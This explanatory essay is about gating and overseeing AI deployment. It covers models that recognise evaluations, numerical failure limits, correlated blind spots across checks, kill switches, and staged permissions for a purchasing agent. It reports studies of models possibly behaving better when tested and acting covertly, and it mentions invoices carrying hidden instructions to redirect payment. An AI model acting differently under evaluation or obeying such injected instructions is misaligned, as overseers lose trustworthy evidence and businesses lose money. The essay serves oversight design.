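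The essay also argues that small companies can't afford the paperwork that large ones can, and that requiring approval for software that produces speech may violate the US constitution. It favours keeping voluntary testing and early access for people who defend computer networks. Gates on particular uses address some of these objections, since a licence for software that reads X-rays doesn't delay the model for everyone else.

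### Tests that a model may recognise

Some AI models, unlike drugs in a clinical trial, can detect that they are being tested. If they behave better during tests, the gate provides weaker evidence.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model a few yes-or-no questions about where a transcript came from. Given a random test transcript and a random real one, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. The weakest models scored 76%, and guessing would give 50%. The newest model from each of the three big US developers did better than that developer's older ones.

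The study asked the models directly, so it shows what they can recognise, not how they act on it. Evidence on their behaviour is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because an obviously dangerous instruction could both look like a test and be easier to refuse. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct response in this test, but then did what the operator asked. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did.

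The doubt alone can leave a gatekeeper without usable evidence. According to the same paper, an outside evaluator declined to assess one model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Training can add to the problem. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that after OpenAI trained models not to scheme, they behaved covertly less often in tests but were also more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests.

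In 2015, car regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. The equivalent for an AI agent is to judge it on real work, with a person checking each action before it takes effect. This is practical for purchase orders, but not for finding out whether a model would help with a biological weapon, because nobody can wait for a real request to test that.

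### What a numerical limit would require

Aviation has an agreed limit for catastrophic failures, one per billion flight hours, but AI has no equivalent. Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set one by deciding the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which it applies. Levy and Perl compare this to a speed limit, which implicitly accepts some deaths in return for mobility. The developer would then test the system, which would pass only if an upper estimate of its failure rate was below the limit. The developer would repeat the test after each significant update.

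One example is a test of a car's emergency braking system. The test takes a picture of a pedestrian and makes many altered copies, with glare, a scratched lens or electronic noise. For each copy, it records the confidence score the system gave its highest-scoring wrong answer. If those scores follow a bell curve, the tester can estimate the chance of a score high enough to cause an error, even if no error occurred. The test repeats this for many pictures, averages the results and adds a safety margin.

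Levy and Perl set the limit at one in a billion and note that a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of sample pictures needed, but they don't calculate it. If *δ* is the limit and *α* is the accepted chance of wrongly passing a system, the formula requires at least ln(1/*α*)/(2*δ*²) pictures, even if the estimated failure rate is zero. A simpler method counts actual failures and requires about ln(1/*α*)/*δ* consecutive trials without a failure. The table uses an *α* of 1%.

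| Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free trials needed, by counting | Pictures needed, by Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 | 23,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 2.3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 billion billion |

The last test would take about 73,000 years at a million pictures a second. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very cautious, but a less cautious method would still need billions of realistic pictures. The bell curve doesn't solve the problem either. In one check on a language model, the estimate was within 0.17 percentage points of the true figure. An error of that size is small if the true figure is about 94%, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a limit of one in a billion.

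The units also differ, because aviation's limit is per hour and the test measures failures per picture. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour, so if a single misread picture could stop the brakes from working, the limit per picture would have to be about 100,000 times stricter.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper, reached much the same conclusion about ordinary software, finding that the amount of testing needed would be impractical. Language models add further problems, because small changes to text often break the bell-curve assumption and the method covers accidents but not attacks. Levy and Perl present the braking example as a proof of concept and haven't certified a real system.

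The first stage is useful even without the second, because it would require somebody to state publicly what failure rate is acceptable, which no frontier developer has done for its safeguards. A limit of one failure in 100 or one in 1,000 is quite testable for an agent whose mistakes do little harm.

### Four checks with the same blind spot

When one gate can't provide enough assurance, adding more helps only if they don't all miss the same faults. Suppose a model passes through four checks, each of which catches half of all faults. If the checks are independent, a fault gets past all four with probability 0.5⁴, so together they catch about 94%. If all four miss the same faults, together they catch only 50%, and the last three just add delay.

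Most real cases probably fall in between. Suppose all four checks miss the same 30% of faults, and each catches five out of seven of the rest, which is half of all faults. Together the four catch about 69.5%, and a fifth check of the same kind raises that to 69.9%. Adding a much weaker check instead of the fifth, one that caught only one fault in five but worked equally well on the faults the others all miss, would raise the 69.5% by about six points.

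Dung and Mai (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that the protection gained by combining AI safety methods depends on whether the methods fail independently. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in one in 10 billion cases if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if they always failed together. Dung and Mai compared seven methods with seven conditions that might defeat them, and tentatively concluded that many of the methods share weaknesses. They recommend favouring research on methods that fail differently, even if those methods are less reliable on their own.

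Using separate teams doesn't guarantee that their mistakes will be independent. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program that people had written separately from the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that programmers with similar training tend to misread a specification in the same way. It adds that several versions can be more reliable than one even when their failures overlap.

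AI models also tend to make overlapping errors. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared programs that 12 models wrote for 224 problems. According to the summary in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), combining five programs by majority vote gave less than half the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer, and between more accurate models. Using one AI model to check another may therefore become less helpful as both improve.

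A release can easily have four checks: the developer's own tests, a second model that reviews the answers, an outside evaluator who runs similar tests, and an automatic monitor. If the released model can tell when it is being tested, the first three may all miss the same behaviour. A customer complaint line is cruder, but it doesn't depend on a test.

### A stop that someone has used

Rosenbacke and colleagues looked well beyond engineering and collected fifty older mechanisms that let somebody say no or check a decision, including football referees, quarantine, Roman tribunes and the two keys needed to launch a nuclear missile. They sorted these by who inside an organisation can say no, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when building outpaces checking. They report that almost every mechanism began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for others.

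The list is useful for ideas but weak as evidence, and its compilers call it illustrative. They chose the examples themselves, and three of the compilers work on tools for reviewing decisions. One example is the devil's advocate, a Catholic Church official who argued against candidates for sainthood. The Church stripped the office of its power in 1983 and then canonized saints faster than ever. But it simplified other parts of the procedure at the same time, so the faster pace doesn't show how much the official's objections had mattered.

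Rosenbacke and colleagues also describe where the analogies fail. An AI developer can't recall published model weights the way a carmaker recalls cars, a bank supervisor's authority ends at the border, and a checklist may fail if the system under inspection can read it and plan around it.

The most useful proposal is a test for any organisation that says it can stop its AI. The organisation must give a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that someone has used or has rehearsed in front of independent observers. If nobody has used or rehearsed the stop, the organisation should say so. Cloudflare's outage in December 2025 supports requiring prior use or rehearsal, since its kill switch failed the first time engineers used it on a new type of rule. But a rehearsal can't show that managers will use the stop when a launch is at stake. The Swiss financial regulator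 had strong powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

### The purchasing agent's gates in full

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register that gives each agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date. The furniture wholesaler from the first example could use such a register to give its agent authority to read, then to write, and then to spend.

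| | Read stock and prices | Write draft orders | Pay invoices up to £200 | What the choice rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Suggestions for past orders, which the clerk compares with what the firm bought | Suggestions for live orders, which the clerk checks | Payments that the agent prepares and the clerk checks and makes | Engineering practice |
| Sample and criterion | 100 orders; the account can't open anything else | 500 suggestions; at most 5 wrong | 300 payments; none wrong | Arithmetic for the sample, judgement for the limit |
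| Decision maker | Operations director | Operations director | Operations director | Experiments on managers |
| Default | No account | Read-only account | The bank refuses the payment | Cases in other industries |
| Waiver | None | Up to two weeks, with a written reason | Up to £500 an invoice for two weeks; never for a new payee | Shuttle waivers for the form, judgement for the figures |
| Expiry | One year | Six months, or a new model | Three months, or a new model | Judgement |
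| Withdrawal | Any access to other data | 5 wrong orders in a batch of 100 | One payment to a wrong account, or two other wrong payments in a month | Arithmetic and judgement |

The director still decides, but the finance manager now writes the criteria, because managers in the experiments on failing products followed a rule more closely when someone else had written it. Those experiments concerned product launches, so the evidence for AI agents is indirect. The director must sign any waiver, and the owner must also sign the second one in a year.

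Permissions are withdrawn automatically, but only a person can restore them. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) applies the same rule to each of an agent's skills, and *Soei* (2026) applies it to programming agents, which lose a level if, for example, a model upgrade makes their results worse. These designs have little track record. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026), which sets out similar steps for agents that analyse satellite images after disasters, reports that no agent has formally passed even the first gate, because no benchmark measures everything the gate requires.

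The write gate is stricter than it looks, because an agent that gets 1% of orders wrong fails it 38% of the time. One that gets 2% wrong has about a 7% chance of passing. The director may accept the 38% failure rate, since a failure only means another 500 suggestions. The withdrawal rule is more forgiving. An agent with a 1% error rate makes five or more mistakes about once in 300 batches of 100, while one whose error rate has risen to 10% does so in 98% of batches.

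An agent's good suggestions don't count towards passing the payment gate. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that skill at analysis is not evidence of skill at acting alone, and that expired evidence can't support a promotion. If the agent prepares 300 payments without a mistake, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% would be wrong. At 300 payments a month of £200 each, that is at most about £600 a month in wrong payments on average, before the firm recovers any of it.

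At a limit of £2,000, the same error rate could cost £6,000 a month, so the finance manager might ask for confidence that fewer than one payment in 500 is wrong. That takes about 1,500 payments without a mistake, or five months. An agent that gets one in 1,000 wrong meets this standard, but it would fail the test more than three times out of four. And if the supplier replaces the model every three months, no model will be in use long enough to finish the test. A person should therefore keep approving the larger invoices, unless the supplier agrees to keep an old version running. The £200 permission would also lapse for one month in every three while a new model repeats its test.

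Checking 300 honest invoices doesn't show how the agent would respond to fraud, such as an invoice with hidden instructions to pay a different account. So the agent can pay only accounts on a list that it can't edit, and the bank enforces the £200 limit and a cap on the daily total. Each month, the clerk looks for wrong payments by comparing the bank record with suppliers' own statements, rather than relying on a second AI model, which might make the same mistakes when reading the same invoices.

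On the first Monday of each month, the director switches off the agent's payments and has it try to pay £1 to a test account on the list, while the firm's outside accountant watches. If the payment goes through, the bank blocks the agent's account until the engineer fixes the switch and the director repeats the test.
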